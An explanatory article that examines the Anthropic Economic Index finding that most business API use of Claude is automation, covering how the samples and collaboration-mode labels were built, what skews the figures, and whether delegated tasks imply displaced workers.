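# The Anthropic Economic Index finding that business API use is mostly automation

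## How the report measured automation

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory, Tamkin and colleagues, 15 September 2025) found that 77% of sampled traffic from businesses and developers who run Claude, Anthropic's AI models, from their own software showed automation, in which the customer hands a task over. Another 12% showed augmentation, in which a person works on the task with Claude. On Claude.ai, the company's chat product, 49% showed automation and 47% showed augmentation. The Economic Index is Anthropic's series of reports and datasets on what people do with Claude. It began in February 2025, and this third edition was the first to cover business customers.

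Those customers reach Claude through an API, or application programming interface, which is a set of commands that lets one computer program use another. Someone on Claude.ai types a message into a web page, reads the reply and decides what to type next. A business with API access writes a program that sends text to Claude and uses the reply, for example by showing it to a shopper, storing it in a database or passing it to another program. The text it sends may include files, data and standing instructions that a developer wrote months earlier. Nobody has to type the request or read the reply. Anthropic (2025) explained in its summary of the findings that Claude.ai subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, while API customers pay by the token, a small chunk of text. "First-party" API customers buy this access directly from Anthropic.

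### The two samples

Appel and colleagues randomly sampled 1 million API transcripts from August 2025, drawing from a pool of first-party customers who make up roughly half of first-party API usage. A random sample of that size has almost no sampling error for the pool. Whether the 77% figure also applies to the other half of the traffic depends on how those customers differ from the ones in the pool, which a bigger sample from the same pool would not show.

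The Claude.ai sample is the same size as the API sample. It contains 1 million conversations from 4 to 11 August, drawn at random from those on the Free and Pro plans that Anthropic's systems had not flagged as possible safety violations. It excludes plans that companies buy for their staff, so the report compares API traffic with individual accounts, and employees' chats on company plans are in neither sample. Both samples cover only about a week, as the API data file has the same dates. The index kept using seven-day samples until June 2026, when Anthropic (2026) began sampling some conversations every day.

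The Claude.ai sample consists of whole conversations of any length, and one person may contribute several. The API sample consists of single prompts and their responses, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. According to the January 2026 edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026), the researchers could not reconstruct sessions because API requests arrive independently, with no metadata linking them to earlier exchanges. A long collaboration may therefore look like a single instruction.

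### From transcript to label

Anthropic processed the 2 million transcripts with Clio, a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built so that the company could study usage without human reviewers. Clio uses a Claude model to answer questions about each transcript, such as what task the user is asking for. It then groups similar answers, uses the model to write a title and summary for each group, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy.

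Clio protects privacy in four steps. The model leaves private details out of its summary of each conversation. Clio then discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. The model also leaves private details out of the group descriptions, and finally it removes any group whose description still contains them. Researchers see the remaining counts and descriptions. The original Clio study and the first index report excluded all API customers.

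The economic part of the method also comes from that first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), which matched conversations to O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. O*NET has nearly 20,000 task entries, too many to show the model at once, so Handa and colleagues arranged them in a tree with 12 broad headings at the top, 474 narrower ones below and the tasks at the bottom. Claude first judges whether the conversation possibly involves an occupational task. If so, it picks the best of the 12 headings, then the best heading under that one, and so on down to a single task. Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand and found the choice acceptable 95% of the time at the top of the tree and 86% at the bottom. The match describes the task but doesn't identify who asked, so a conversation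 in which someone plans their own meals may be matched to a dietitian's task.

O*NET describes human jobs, and many requests to Claude fit it badly. Appel and colleagues therefore also used a taxonomy that Claude built by grouping the requests themselves at three levels of detail.

The collaboration mode describes how the person and the model divided the work, which neither taxonomy records. Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's own models, assigned one of five modes to each transcript. The definitions below follow Appel and colleagues, and the examples come from Handa and colleagues.

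| Mode | Group | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The user hands over a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth | A request to put technical documentation into Markdown format |
| Feedback loop | Automation | The user hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | A user pastes in a failing script, tries the fix, then pastes in the next error |
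| Task iteration | Augmentation | The user and Claude refine the work together | A user asks for a marketing strategy, then for concrete metrics in it |
| Learning | Augmentation | The user wants information or an explanation | A question about how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | The user asks for feedback on their own work | A user asks whether the logic of their database query is right |

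In their prompt for this step, Handa and colleagues told the model to choose the pattern that appears most often if a conversation shows several. They also allowed it to answer "None" when it was unsure or had too little context, and encouraged it to use that answer liberally.

The number of messages does not determine whether a conversation counts as automation or augmentation. Someone who spends an hour pasting error messages back to Claude is in a feedback loop, which counts as automation, while a single question about neural networks counts as augmentation. A feedback loop differs from task iteration in that the person reports how the output performed instead of contributing changes to it. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, and the classifier has only the text to work from.

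### Two cases worked through

For example, a wholesaler's accounting program might receive a supplier's invoice and send the text to Claude with a standing instruction to return the supplier's name, the date, the invoice number and the total. Claude would return the four fields, and the program would write them into the ledger. If the API sample included this exchange, it would count as one record.

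For a request to extract data from an invoice, the answer to the screening question is yes. Claude uses the O*NET hierarchy to classify the request, most likely as a bookkeeping or billing task under office and administrative occupations. The bottom-up taxonomy groups it with other requests to extract data from business documents. Sonnet 4 then sees only an instruction and a result, with no sign of anyone refining, learning or checking, so it labels the record directive, which adds one to the automation count. Each invoice is a separate request, so a customer with 10,000 invoices a week produces 10,000 records that the sample could include.

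A job-seeker on Claude.ai pastes in a cover letter and asks for a better version. Over the next five turns she shortens the opening, adds a job she had forgotten, rejects a sentence as boastful, asks for a warmer ending and trims the letter to a page. These six turns make up one conversation, which has the same weight in the Claude.ai sample as the invoice has in the API sample.

The O*NET match may look odd here because the classifier picks the task *the assistant* is performing. That could plausibly be a careers adviser's task, since O*NET has an entry for instructing people in job search strategies and résumé writing. Appel and colleagues' bottom-up taxonomy fits better because it has a cluster for help with writing and improving cover letters, within a broader one for career documents. Sonnet 4 would label the conversation "task iteration", which counts as augmentation.

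### Records that fit no mode, and cells too small to publish

Anthropic classified 77% of API records as automation and 12% as augmentation, which leaves 11% in neither category. The dataset's documentation has two labels for the rest. Anthropic uses "none" for records that show no collaboration pattern, and "not_classified" for records it filtered for privacy or could not classify. On Claude.ai, the remaining share in August was only 3.9%, according to Anthropic. The API's share may be larger because a single prompt and response often gives little context to judge by, but this is a guess.

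Even if every missing record were augmentation, API use would still be mostly automation, by 77% to 23%. Excluding those records raises the automation share to about 87% on the API and 51% on Claude.ai. Either method is defensible if it is applied to both products. The two methods are easy to mix up because the processed Claude.ai file gives automation as a share of classifiable conversations only, while the published 49% is a share of all conversations.

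Privacy filtering causes a subtler problem at the task level. In the Claude.ai data, the filter removes any cell, such as one task in one country, with fewer than 15 conversations or 5 accounts, and any bottom-up cluster with fewer than 500 conversations or 250 accounts. Filtering hardly affects the overall 77%, which is based on about 770,000 records. It does affect the task-by-task comparison, in which Appel and colleagues found more automation than augmentation in 97% of O*NET tasks on the API. When they could not observe a mode's share for a task, they entered it as 0%.

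Suppose a rare task has 40 records, of which 16 are directive, 12 are task iteration and 12 are learning. Augmentation leads by 24 to 16. But with a threshold of 15, both augmentation counts are dropped, and the task enters the comparison as 40% automation and 0% augmentation. Augmentation is spread over three modes and automation over two, so the rule will tend to favor automation for rare tasks. It is hard to say how much of the 97% this explains, but probably not most of it, since the same rule applied to Claude.ai, where automation led in only 47% of tasks.

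### How much depends on the classifier

The previous edition of the index, in March 2025, used an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to assign the modes. Automation on Claude.ai had risen since then, and the switch to Sonnet 4 was one possible cause. Appel and colleagues therefore reclassified the August Claude.ai data with Sonnet 3.7. This gave an automation share of 45%, compared with 49% using Sonnet 4. The directive share still rose when measured with the older model, so the change of model did not fully explain the trend.

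A four-point difference could change which group is larger on Claude.ai, but it is small next to the 28-point gap between Claude.ai and the API. Anthropic later described the effect of changing the classifier as generally modest, which is consistent with this result. But this evidence comes from Claude.ai conversations, as does the hand check that Handa and colleagues did for the first report. They checked 150 conversations from users who had sent Anthropic feedback, which allowed its researchers to read them, and human raters agreed that 90.7% had the best available label. An API record may not involve a person, so error rates from chat may not apply. Still, to bring the API's 77% down to the Claude.ai level, the classifier would have to be wrongly labeling more than a quarter of all API records as automation, which seems unlikely on this evidence.

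Anthropic (2025) released the data under a CC-BY license and the code under an MIT license, so outside researchers can rework the figures. The API file gives counts and percentages for the whole sample by O*NET task, request cluster and collaboration mode. It also gives the mix of modes within each task and the relative length and cost of the records. It contains no transcripts and no breakdown by country, customer or industry.

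## What businesses delegate, and how Claude.ai use differs

Software work is the largest part of what API customers send to Claude. Appel and colleagues matched 44% of API traffic to tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 36% on Claude.ai. Office and administrative work came second on the API, while education, which includes help with coursework as well as the work of teachers, came second on Claude.ai.

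| Occupational group of the task | API | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 44% | 36% |
| Office and administrative support | 10% | 8% |
| Life, physical and social science | 7% | 7% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 5% | 8% |
| Educational instruction and library | 4% | 12% |
| Sales | 4% | 2% |
| Management | 3% | 3% |
| Business and financial operations | 3% | 3% |

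The tilt toward software may partly reflect which firms had adopted AI by then. In early August 2025, one in four businesses in the US information sector told the Census Bureau that they used AI, compared with fewer than one in ten businesses overall.

Among the clusters that Claude formed from the requests, the two largest each account for about 6% of API traffic. One covers fixing technical problems in software development, and the other covers debugging and building the parts of web applications that users see. Building business software and developing or evaluating AI systems follow at about 5% each. The 15 largest clusters cover about half of all API traffic. Of these, only marketing and other professional writing (4.7%) and processing business and recruitment data (1.9%) clearly fall outside software and security.

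### What the 77% is a share of

News coverage tended to merge these occupational shares with the automation figure. Claims Journal's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that businesses primarily use Claude for administrative tasks and coding, which fairly describes API traffic as a whole. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic data reveals enterprise AI usage patterns* (2025) went further, reporting that 77% of businesses delegate complete tasks, mainly administrative and coding ones.

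Coding (44%) and office work (10%) together make up 54% of all API traffic, whatever the collaboration mode. Even if every coding and office record showed automation, other work would have to supply at least 23 of the 77 percentage points of automated traffic, or about 30% of automated records. The true proportion is probably higher, since some coding records must be augmentation.

The 77% is a share of records, not of businesses. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Releases Report that Suggests AI Has ‘Potential’ to Displace Workers* confused the two, as Wallstreetcn did. Heavier users count for more in the figure, and a single customer may well both automate and augment. Without a breakdown by customer, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how many businesses mostly automate.

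### Later changes in the mix

Anthropic reported in the January 2026 edition of the index that office and administrative tasks had risen to 13% of API records by November 2025, and computer and mathematical tasks to 46%. (A later chapter of the same edition gives 15% and 52%, perhaps because it leaves out records that match no task.) Anthropic took the increase in office tasks as a sign that businesses were automating more of their routine back-office work.

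Each example it gave accounted for less than 0.5% of API traffic: writing cold sales emails to other businesses (0.47%), drafting replies to business correspondence (0.28%), building and maintaining invoice-processing systems (0.24%), sorting emails (0.23%) and managing calendars (0.16%). These add up to less than 1.4%, so most of the office category must consist of other uses.

In data from February 2026, Anthropic found two kinds of workflow whose shares of API traffic had at least doubled in three months. In sales outreach, Claude researches potential customers, fills in missing customer data and drafts cold emails. In trading, it monitors markets or a customer's positions, proposes specific investments and keeps traders informed. Anthropic singled these out because they had grown, so they don't show how API use was changing in general. A share can also double and still be small, as when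 it rises from 0.5% to 1%.

Coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become a large share of the sampled traffic.

### Does the mix of tasks explain the gap?

In August 2025, the automation share was 28 points higher on the API than on Claude.ai, or about 35 points higher counting only records with a mode. Nearly all of this gap seems to come from the directive mode, in which the user hands a task over outright. In November 2025, Anthropic classed 64% of API records as directive, compared with 32% of Claude.ai conversations. Total automation was about 75% on the API and 45% on Claude.ai, which leaves 11% and 13% for feedback loops.

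A rough test using the occupational shares suggests that differences in the type of work explain less than half of the 28-point gap in automation share between the API and Claude.ai. API customers may bring tasks that anyone would hand over, while Claude.ai users bring essays, lessons and other work that invites discussion. If everything outside the table's eight groups counts as a ninth, matching the API's occupational mix would mean moving about 12% of Claude.ai conversations to a different group, mostly from education to computing. Even if every one of those conversations changed from augmentation to automation, Claude.ai's automation share would rise by only 12 points. A realistic figure is much lower, because no occupational group is all automation or all augmentation.

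The gap could still come from the mix of tasks inside each group. Computing, for example, includes both explaining a programming concept and correcting a faulty line of code. In Appel and colleagues' task-by-task comparison, automated use was more common than collaborative use in 97.9% of O*NET tasks on the API and 47.0% on Claude.ai. If the mix alone explained the gap, each task would have about the same automation share on both products, and the API could reach 97.9% only if the tasks that people do collaboratively on Claude.ai hardly ever appeared in API traffic.

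Education and arts tasks do appear in API use, judging by their occupational groups. In a related analysis of the API sample, Appel and colleagues plotted 2,054 tasks, of which 147 were in education and 113 in arts and media. If the automation comparison covers the same tasks, only about 43 were not automation-dominant. Even if all 43 were in education, most education tasks on the API would still be automation-dominant. This suggests that people and programs use Claude differently for the same tasks. Appel and colleagues attribute the difference to API customers using Claude from within their own software.

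### Limits of the task count

The 97.9% is weaker evidence than it looks because every task counts equally, however often it is used. Fixing errors in software, which made up one in ten API records in November 2025, has the same weight as a task with a few dozen records. In August, the least-used 80% of tasks accounted for only 10.5% of API traffic and 12.7% of Claude.ai traffic, so the task-based percentages for both mostly describe tasks that people rarely bring to Claude. The counting method can also change whether automation or augmentation leads. On Claude.ai, automation led slightly by number of conversations (49% to 47%), while augmentation led by number of tasks (53% to 47%).

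A task also counts as automation-dominant whether automation leads by one point or ninety, so a small shift across many evenly balanced tasks could greatly change the count.

Many of these tasks also have so few records that counting missing modes as zero can tilt the result toward automation. Dividing 10.5% of a million records among 80% of the 2,054 tasks gives an average of about 64 records per task. If the API threshold was 15 records, as on Claude.ai, a mode would need almost a quarter of such a task's records to appear in the data. The 97.9% is therefore probably somewhat too high.

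A better test would weight tasks by volume. Appel and colleagues used such a method to compare countries: they multiplied each task's share of a country's usage by the global automation rate for that task and added up the results. The same calculation works for the two products:

expected automation share = sum over tasks of (task's share of API traffic × task's automation rate on Claude.ai)

The mix of tasks would explain almost none of the difference if the result was close to 49%, and almost all of it if the result was close to 77%. Both data files give the modes within each task, so an outside researcher could do this calculation, though the same missing modes would limit it.

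In June 2026, Anthropic made a similar comparison of Claude Code with chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. It rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, which is different from whether the user handed over the task. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when producing the same kind of thing, and one third from differences in what they produced. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. The difference persisted when both sides used the same class of model. These results don't measure the gap between the API and Claude.ai, but they make a large difference within tasks more believable.

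Even when API and Claude.ai use differ within the same task, the difference may partly come from the work itself. An O*NET entry about debugging covers both making a small fix to one function and reworking an entire codebase. In November 2025, Anthropic estimated that a person working alone would need 1.7 hours for the average API task and 3.1 hours for the average Claude.ai task. A business may give Claude a small, well-defined part of a job that a Claude.ai user would give it in full.

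### Businesses and consumers

In its summary of the September 2025 report, Anthropic described API customers as business users and contrasted them with consumers on Claude.ai. Four months later, it said more carefully that the API *mostly* captures uses by businesses. The contrast is useful shorthand, but both labels are approximate.

People also use Claude.ai for work. In November 2025, Anthropic classed 46% of Claude.ai conversations as work, 35% as personal and 19% as coursework. An accountant who uses her own paid Pro plan at the office counts as a consumer in this comparison.

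On the API, 74% of records were work, so about a quarter were not. Some API customers are individual developers working on their own projects. Businesses also build products for private individuals. When a student uses a company's tutoring app, for example, the API customer is a business but the use is coursework. Anthropic later found that personal use of the API rises at weekends, as it does on Claude.ai, though from a lower base.

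The difference in purpose can't by itself account for the gap in automation, which was about 30 points that month. The share of work use differs by 28 points between the two products, so even if all work use showed automation and no other use did, on either product, the automation shares would differ by only 28 points. Under any less extreme assumption, purpose explains much less. If work use was 30 points more automated than other use, for instance, the difference in purpose would produce a gap of about 8 points.

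How customers reach Claude probably matters more than who they are, so "API versus chat" would describe the comparison more accurately than "business versus consumer".

### Cost and the choice of tasks

API customers pay by the token, so tasks with long inputs and outputs cost them more. Appel and colleagues found that customers still tend to use Claude more for expensive tasks than for cheap ones. Computer and mathematical tasks, for example, cost over 50% more than sales tasks on average but are far more common.

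Across 22 occupational groups, a group whose tasks cost 1% more on average had about 3% more usage (an elasticity of 2.96). Coding is expensive because it involves a lot of text, and popular because Claude is good at it and developers can easily put it to use, so the correlation doesn't show that higher costs attract customers. The sample is also small, and differences in cost account for less than a quarter of the variation in usage.

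Appel and colleagues therefore also compared tasks that were more alike. They used only tasks that appeared in both the API and Claude.ai samples, and controlled for occupational group and for how Claude.ai users divided the work with Claude. The relationship between cost and usage then reversed, and tasks that cost 1% more had 0.29% less usage. By this estimate, a task that costs twice as much as a similar one has about 18% less usage, and customers spend about 64% more on it in total.

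This suggests the API bill matters little when firms decide what to automate. Appel and colleagues think firms look mainly at whether Claude can do the task well and whether automating it is worth much more than the tokens cost. That is plausible if the alternative is paying for an hour of a programmer's time.

They called the estimate with controls preliminary, and there are several reasons to agree. After the controls, cost explains only 2.5% of the remaining variation in usage. Customers also partly determine what a task costs, since a firm that relies heavily on Claude for a task has good reason to shorten its prompts. This would make heavily used tasks cheaper even if price had no effect on demand. The sample also leaves out tasks that were too expensive for anyone to try, which would make customers look less sensitive to cost than they are. Finally, the estimate compares tasks at one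 point in time, so it doesn't show what customers would do if Anthropic raised its prices or a competitor cut theirs.

Later data on model choice suggest that API customers do weigh a model's cost against the value of the task, and do so more than Claude.ai users. Opus, the most capable class of Claude model in the February 2026 sample, costs more per token than the others. Anthropic found that for every additional $10 in the hourly wage of people who normally do a task, the share of traffic that used Opus rose by 2.8 percentage points on the API and 1.5 points on Claude.ai.

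## What the automation label does and does not show

In discussions of business AI, "automation" can mean at least three things: someone hands over a task with little back-and-forth, a process runs unattended so that nobody reads the request or the reply, or a machine takes over a task that a worker used to do. The Economic Index measures only the first, because its classifier works from transcripts and has no other information about the firm.

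The index would count a use of Claude as automation whether or not a person checks the output, and whether or not it takes over a worker's task. For example, it would count a manager having Claude translate a letter and then correcting the translation before sending it. It would also count a program that translates a million old forum posts unattended, even if nobody would have paid a translator to do that work.

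The line between automation and augmentation is sometimes unclear. In June 2026, Anthropic gave the example of a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Anthropic called this a feedback loop, which counts as automation, but it could just as easily be called task iteration, which counts as augmentation. This matters little on the API, where feedback loops are a small part of automation.

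### How much of the figure describes the interface

Appel and colleagues treated the 77% as unsurprising, writing that programmatic access "naturally lends itself to automation" because a business supplies the context, Claude does the task, and the output goes straight to end users or other software.

The API can raise the measured automation share in two ways. Firms may hand over more work when they connect Claude to their software, or the sample may miss collaboration because it contains only single exchanges. In the January 2026 edition, Appel and colleagues acknowledged that this limit on the data explains part of the difference from Claude.ai, but they did not estimate how much.

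The published figures put a rough limit on how much of the 35-point gap in augmentation between Claude.ai and the API could come from cutting conversations into single exchanges. Cutting them up mostly hides task iteration, since one exchange rarely shows two parties refining something. It should hide much less learning or validation, because a question about neural networks or a request to check a database query is recognizable on its own. A table in Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) shows that in February 2026 those two modes made up about 26% of Claude.ai conversations from accounts less than six months old and 30% from older ones. On the API in August 2025, all augmentation came to 12%. Even if cutting up the Claude.ai conversations hid every case of task iteration, about 14 points of the gap would remain. This estimate is only approximate, because the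 months differ and some of those 14 points must come from the coursework on Claude.ai.

Anthropic could test this by classifying single exchanges drawn at random from Claude.ai conversations. If the automation share of those exchanges were near 77%, most of the gap would be an artifact of comparing single API exchanges with whole Claude.ai conversations.

There is good reason to think the 77% reflects what firms want as well as the interface they use, because firms choose the interface. A firm that wants its analysts to think through problems with Claude can buy them chat accounts. Paying developers to connect Claude to the billing system makes sense mainly if the firm doesn't want an employee in every exchange. The large gap between API and chat use within the same O*NET tasks supports this interpretation.

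The finding that business API use is mostly automation seems right, but it doesn't cover how firms use AI in general. Neither sample includes company chat plans, so if a firm had hundreds of employees chatting with Claude all day and ran one small batch job, only the batch job would appear in the data.

### A batch job, a chatbot and a coding agent

Suppose a retailer's program sends the day's product reviews to Claude every night, asks for the main complaint in each, and stores the answers in a table that nobody opens. The classifier would almost certainly label these records directive, and the process does run unattended. But the transcripts would look the same whether the retailer had laid off a clerk who used to sort the reviews or had never had anyone sort them.

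The label also doesn't depend on how well the work is done. If Claude misreads half of a batch of reviews and nobody notices, the records still count as automation. In the November 2025 data, Claude judged that it had succeeded at 49% of API tasks and 67% of Claude.ai tasks. Appel and colleagues suggested that chat users may do better because they can clarify and correct. A record from the middle of a session may also look like a failure only because the work isn't finished.

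A customer-service chatbot is harder to classify. A customer might ask why she was charged twice, give her order number, object to the first answer and then accept a refund. This exchange would be one conversation on Claude.ai but four records on the API, any of which could be sampled without the others. Her opening question could be classified as learning, which is a form of augmentation, while her order number might look like part of an instruction or fit no mode.

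In automated customer support, the "user" in the index's definitions is the customer, so the customer's participation doesn't show that an employee took part. If the company's staff used to answer such questions, a machine has taken over a worker's task even when the index counts the conversation as augmentation. Anthropic reported that customer-service tasks, including automated support for payment and billing problems, are common in API traffic.

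The main problem with coding agents is that one request can produce many records. When a developer asks for a fix to a login page, the agent calls Claude repeatedly as it reads files, edits code, runs tests and reads the errors. Anthropic explained in March 2026 that Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, which the index labels as distinct tasks.

A hypothetical example illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose people make 1,000 requests through the API. In 900 of them, someone exchanges a single message with Claude through a company's product, and half of these exchanges count as automation. The other 100 go to a coding agent, and each leads to 40 calls, all labeled directive.

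| Invented example | Requests | Automated requests | Records | Automated records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exchanges | 900 | 450 | 900 | 450 |
| Coding agent | 100 | 100 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 550 (55%) | 4,900 | 4,450 (91%) |

The agent handles a tenth of the requests but produces more than four fifths of the records, so the automation share is 55% by request and 91% by record.

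The distortion could also lower the automation share. A call from the middle of an agent's session may contain little more than a test result and no instruction, so the classifier may label it "none". If it did so for 30 of every 40 calls, only 1,450 of the 4,900 records, or about 30%, would count as automation, even though nobody had changed how they worked.

The developer is also involved in this process. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that in a typical session people make most decisions about what to do and Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. A classifier that processes one call at a time would miss much of this division of labor.

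### Traffic outside the sample

The August sample excluded about half of first-party API usage. If both halves produce similar numbers of records, the automation rate in the excluded half would have to be below 23% to bring the total under 50%. That is possible but would need some explanation, because the excluded customers would have to behave very differently from the included ones.

Businesses can also use Claude through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud Vertex, the two companies' cloud services for AI models. Anthropic does not count that traffic as first-party. Calculating a similar bound would require knowing how much traffic goes through those services. Companies that already keep their data with Amazon or Google have a reason to use Claude there, so the customers missing from the first-party data may well include many large firms. Whether they automate more or less than direct customers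 is unknown.

### The automation share in later editions

| Sample | Claude.ai automation | Claude.ai augmentation | API automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | Not covered |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | 44% | 53% | Sharply lower |

The February percentages for Claude.ai come from Business Data Solutions, and the other figures come from the index reports. Of the samples up to February, only August's had more automation than augmentation on Claude.ai.

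Appel and colleagues suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory that persists between conversations, may have encouraged people to collaborate more by November. They still saw an underlying trend toward automation, because November's 45% was above the 41% of January 2025. The evidence for that trend is thin, because for November they switched the classifier from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 and included subscribers to the Max plan, whom the August sample had left out. Reclassifying the August data with an older model had moved the automation share by four points, as much as the share fell from August to November. The Claude.ai figures are stronger evidence of a split that has stayed fairly even than of a trend in either direction.

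In September 2025, Appel and colleagues offered two explanations for the growth of directive use on Claude.ai. Claude might have become better at getting things right the first time, or people might have learned to delegate with practice. Later data are some evidence against the second explanation. According to Business Data Solutions, in February 2026 users with accounts at least six months old used the directive mode in 29% of conversations, compared with 38% for users with newer accounts. Anthropic acknowledged that this went against its earlier hypothesis that experienced users might automate more. Early adopters may differ from newcomers in other ways, so individuals may still delegate more as they gain experience.

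By February 2026, automation on the API had "decreased sharply", according to Anthropic, while augmentation had risen only slightly. Anthropic gave no reason for the fall.

If these are shares of all records, as in the earlier editions, the share that fits neither category must have grown. The fall in automation came with only a small rise in augmentation, so it is little evidence that businesses had begun to collaborate with Claude instead of delegating to it. Anthropic evidently did not draw that conclusion either, because in the same report it described API workflows as far more likely to be directive.

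Anthropic also did not attribute the fall to Claude Code, although Claude Code made up a large share of the sampled traffic by then. Anthropic said the February sample included Claude Code, but Appel and colleagues did not mention it when describing the August API sample. The two samples may therefore cover quite different mixes of products, so the fall is weak evidence about whether any particular business changed how it used Claude.

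### Autonomy as a separate measure

In January 2026, Appel and colleagues introduced a 1-to-5 rating of AI autonomy, which measures how much decision-making a user leaves to Claude. To show how this differs from automation, they gave the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French, where the user hands over the whole task but leaves Claude little to decide. A request for a website would probably score much higher on autonomy, even if the user then spent an hour revising the result with Claude.

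API use was more automated in November 2025, but Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average. This makes sense if businesses often hand over a task completely because it involves few decisions, as when a program asks for four fields from an invoice. The 77% automation figure is therefore a poor guide to how much firms trust Claude's judgment.

The autonomy ratings also have weaknesses. Appel and colleagues compared their new classifiers with a human researcher's ratings on a small set of Claude.ai transcripts. For the API, they tested the classifiers on internal and synthetic data. They claimed only that the measures are directionally accurate. Each API record is still a single exchange, so a rating may miss the freedom an agent has over a whole session.

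The June 2026 comparison that put Claude Code 0.37 points above chat and Cowork avoids this problem, because Anthropic rated Claude Code by the session. Claude Code was ahead for 26 of the 31 kinds of output shown, including scripts and code snippets, where it led by 0.53 points.

Better models explain at most part of Claude Code's higher score. Opus served 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But among sessions and conversations that used Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model. People who are more willing to delegate may also be more likely to choose Claude Code, in which case the 0.26-point difference would partly reflect who uses it.

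The number of prompts and the autonomy score also don't measure the work that people do outside the session. A typical blog post written with Claude Code involves a single human prompt, but that prompt might be one line or a detailed brief with notes and a draft attached. The user might then publish the result unchanged or spend the afternoon rewriting it in another program.

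## Whether delegated tasks mean displaced workers

News coverage soon connected the 77% figure to job losses, as in Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025). Appel and colleagues wrote more cautiously that automation could displace workers in the roles businesses are most likely to automate, but that the implications are "not entirely clear". Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told Fortune (2025) that the report was not meant to draw conclusions about future effects on the labor market. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had predicted that AI could wipe out half of entry-level jobs. Claims Journal reported that Anthropic's head of external affairs said "We don't know" when asked whether the report supported that prediction.

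Displacement here means that workers lose jobs, hiring or hours because AI does tasks they did or would have done. Getting from the 77% to displacement takes an argument with several steps:

1. Firms delegate whole tasks to Claude.
2. Paid workers did those tasks, or would have done them.
3. Neither extra output nor other tasks absorb the hours this frees.
4. So firms employ fewer people, or employ them for fewer hours.

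The API figure is evidence for the first step only.

### A team of ten

Suppose ten people at a bookkeeping firm each work 40 hours a week, or 400 hours in all. The firm connects Claude to its software, and Claude takes over tasks that used to fill 40% of those hours. The remaining work takes 240 hours, enough for six people. To keep all ten busy, the firm would need 67% more business, because 400 is 67% more than 240.

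In general, if Claude takes over a share *s* of the hours, volume has to grow by *s* / (1 − *s*) to keep everyone employed.

| Share of hours delegated | Workers needed at constant volume | Growth needed to keep ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 25% |
| 40% | 6 | 67% |
| 60% | 4 | 150% |
| 90% | 1 | 900% |

*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes an optimistic argument Amodei made in May 2026 that applies to the last row. He argued that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. That saves all the jobs only if customers want ten times as much output.

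Whether delegated tasks displace workers depends partly on price. If wages are the bookkeeping firm's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, its price falls by 40%. The firm would then have to sell 67% more to keep all ten workers, which it can do if customers spend as much in total as before. If wages are only half of the firm's costs, the price falls by 20%, and customers would have to spend a third more in total for all ten to keep their jobs.

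The example also assumes that delegation creates no new work. At Anthropic, employees spend about 22% of their time managing Claude agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). If the bookkeepers spent the same share of their time managing agents, the firm would need about 7.7 of them at constant volume, and all ten if volume grew by 30%.

### Do the premises hold?

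Firms can have a high share of automated records and still delegate little of anyone's job, since one record may cover only a few fields of an invoice. McCrory pointed out in July 2026 that there is no occupation in O*NET for which Claude handles every task. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

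A firm can need fewer people without delegating anyone's whole job. If delegation frees a fifth of each of ten bookkeepers' time, it saves the work of two people. But the firm may not cut any jobs if the ten work in different offices on different things, because it can't easily combine the hours saved.

Claude also does some work that nobody would have paid a person to do. In the same staff survey, employees estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have happened, which implies that the other 73% would have. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, classified about 100 pieces of software that these companies had built with AI and found that 80% automated tasks people used to do by hand, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*. Neither source measured API traffic, but together they make it likely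 that people used to do much of the work that businesses delegate.

The premise about freed hours is the most doubtful of the three. Among the uses in *Working with AI* that had a clear benefit, 55% raised output and 19% cut costs, according to *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅. One executive in the study found that employees were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them so they could walk their dogs. Meetings can absorb time too. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

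Higher output doesn't settle whether AI displaces workers, because a firm can grow without hiring. One startup in the interviews said it would need four times as many staff without AI. Nobody there lost a job, but hires that never happen also count as displacement if the startup would have grown as large without AI, which it might not have.

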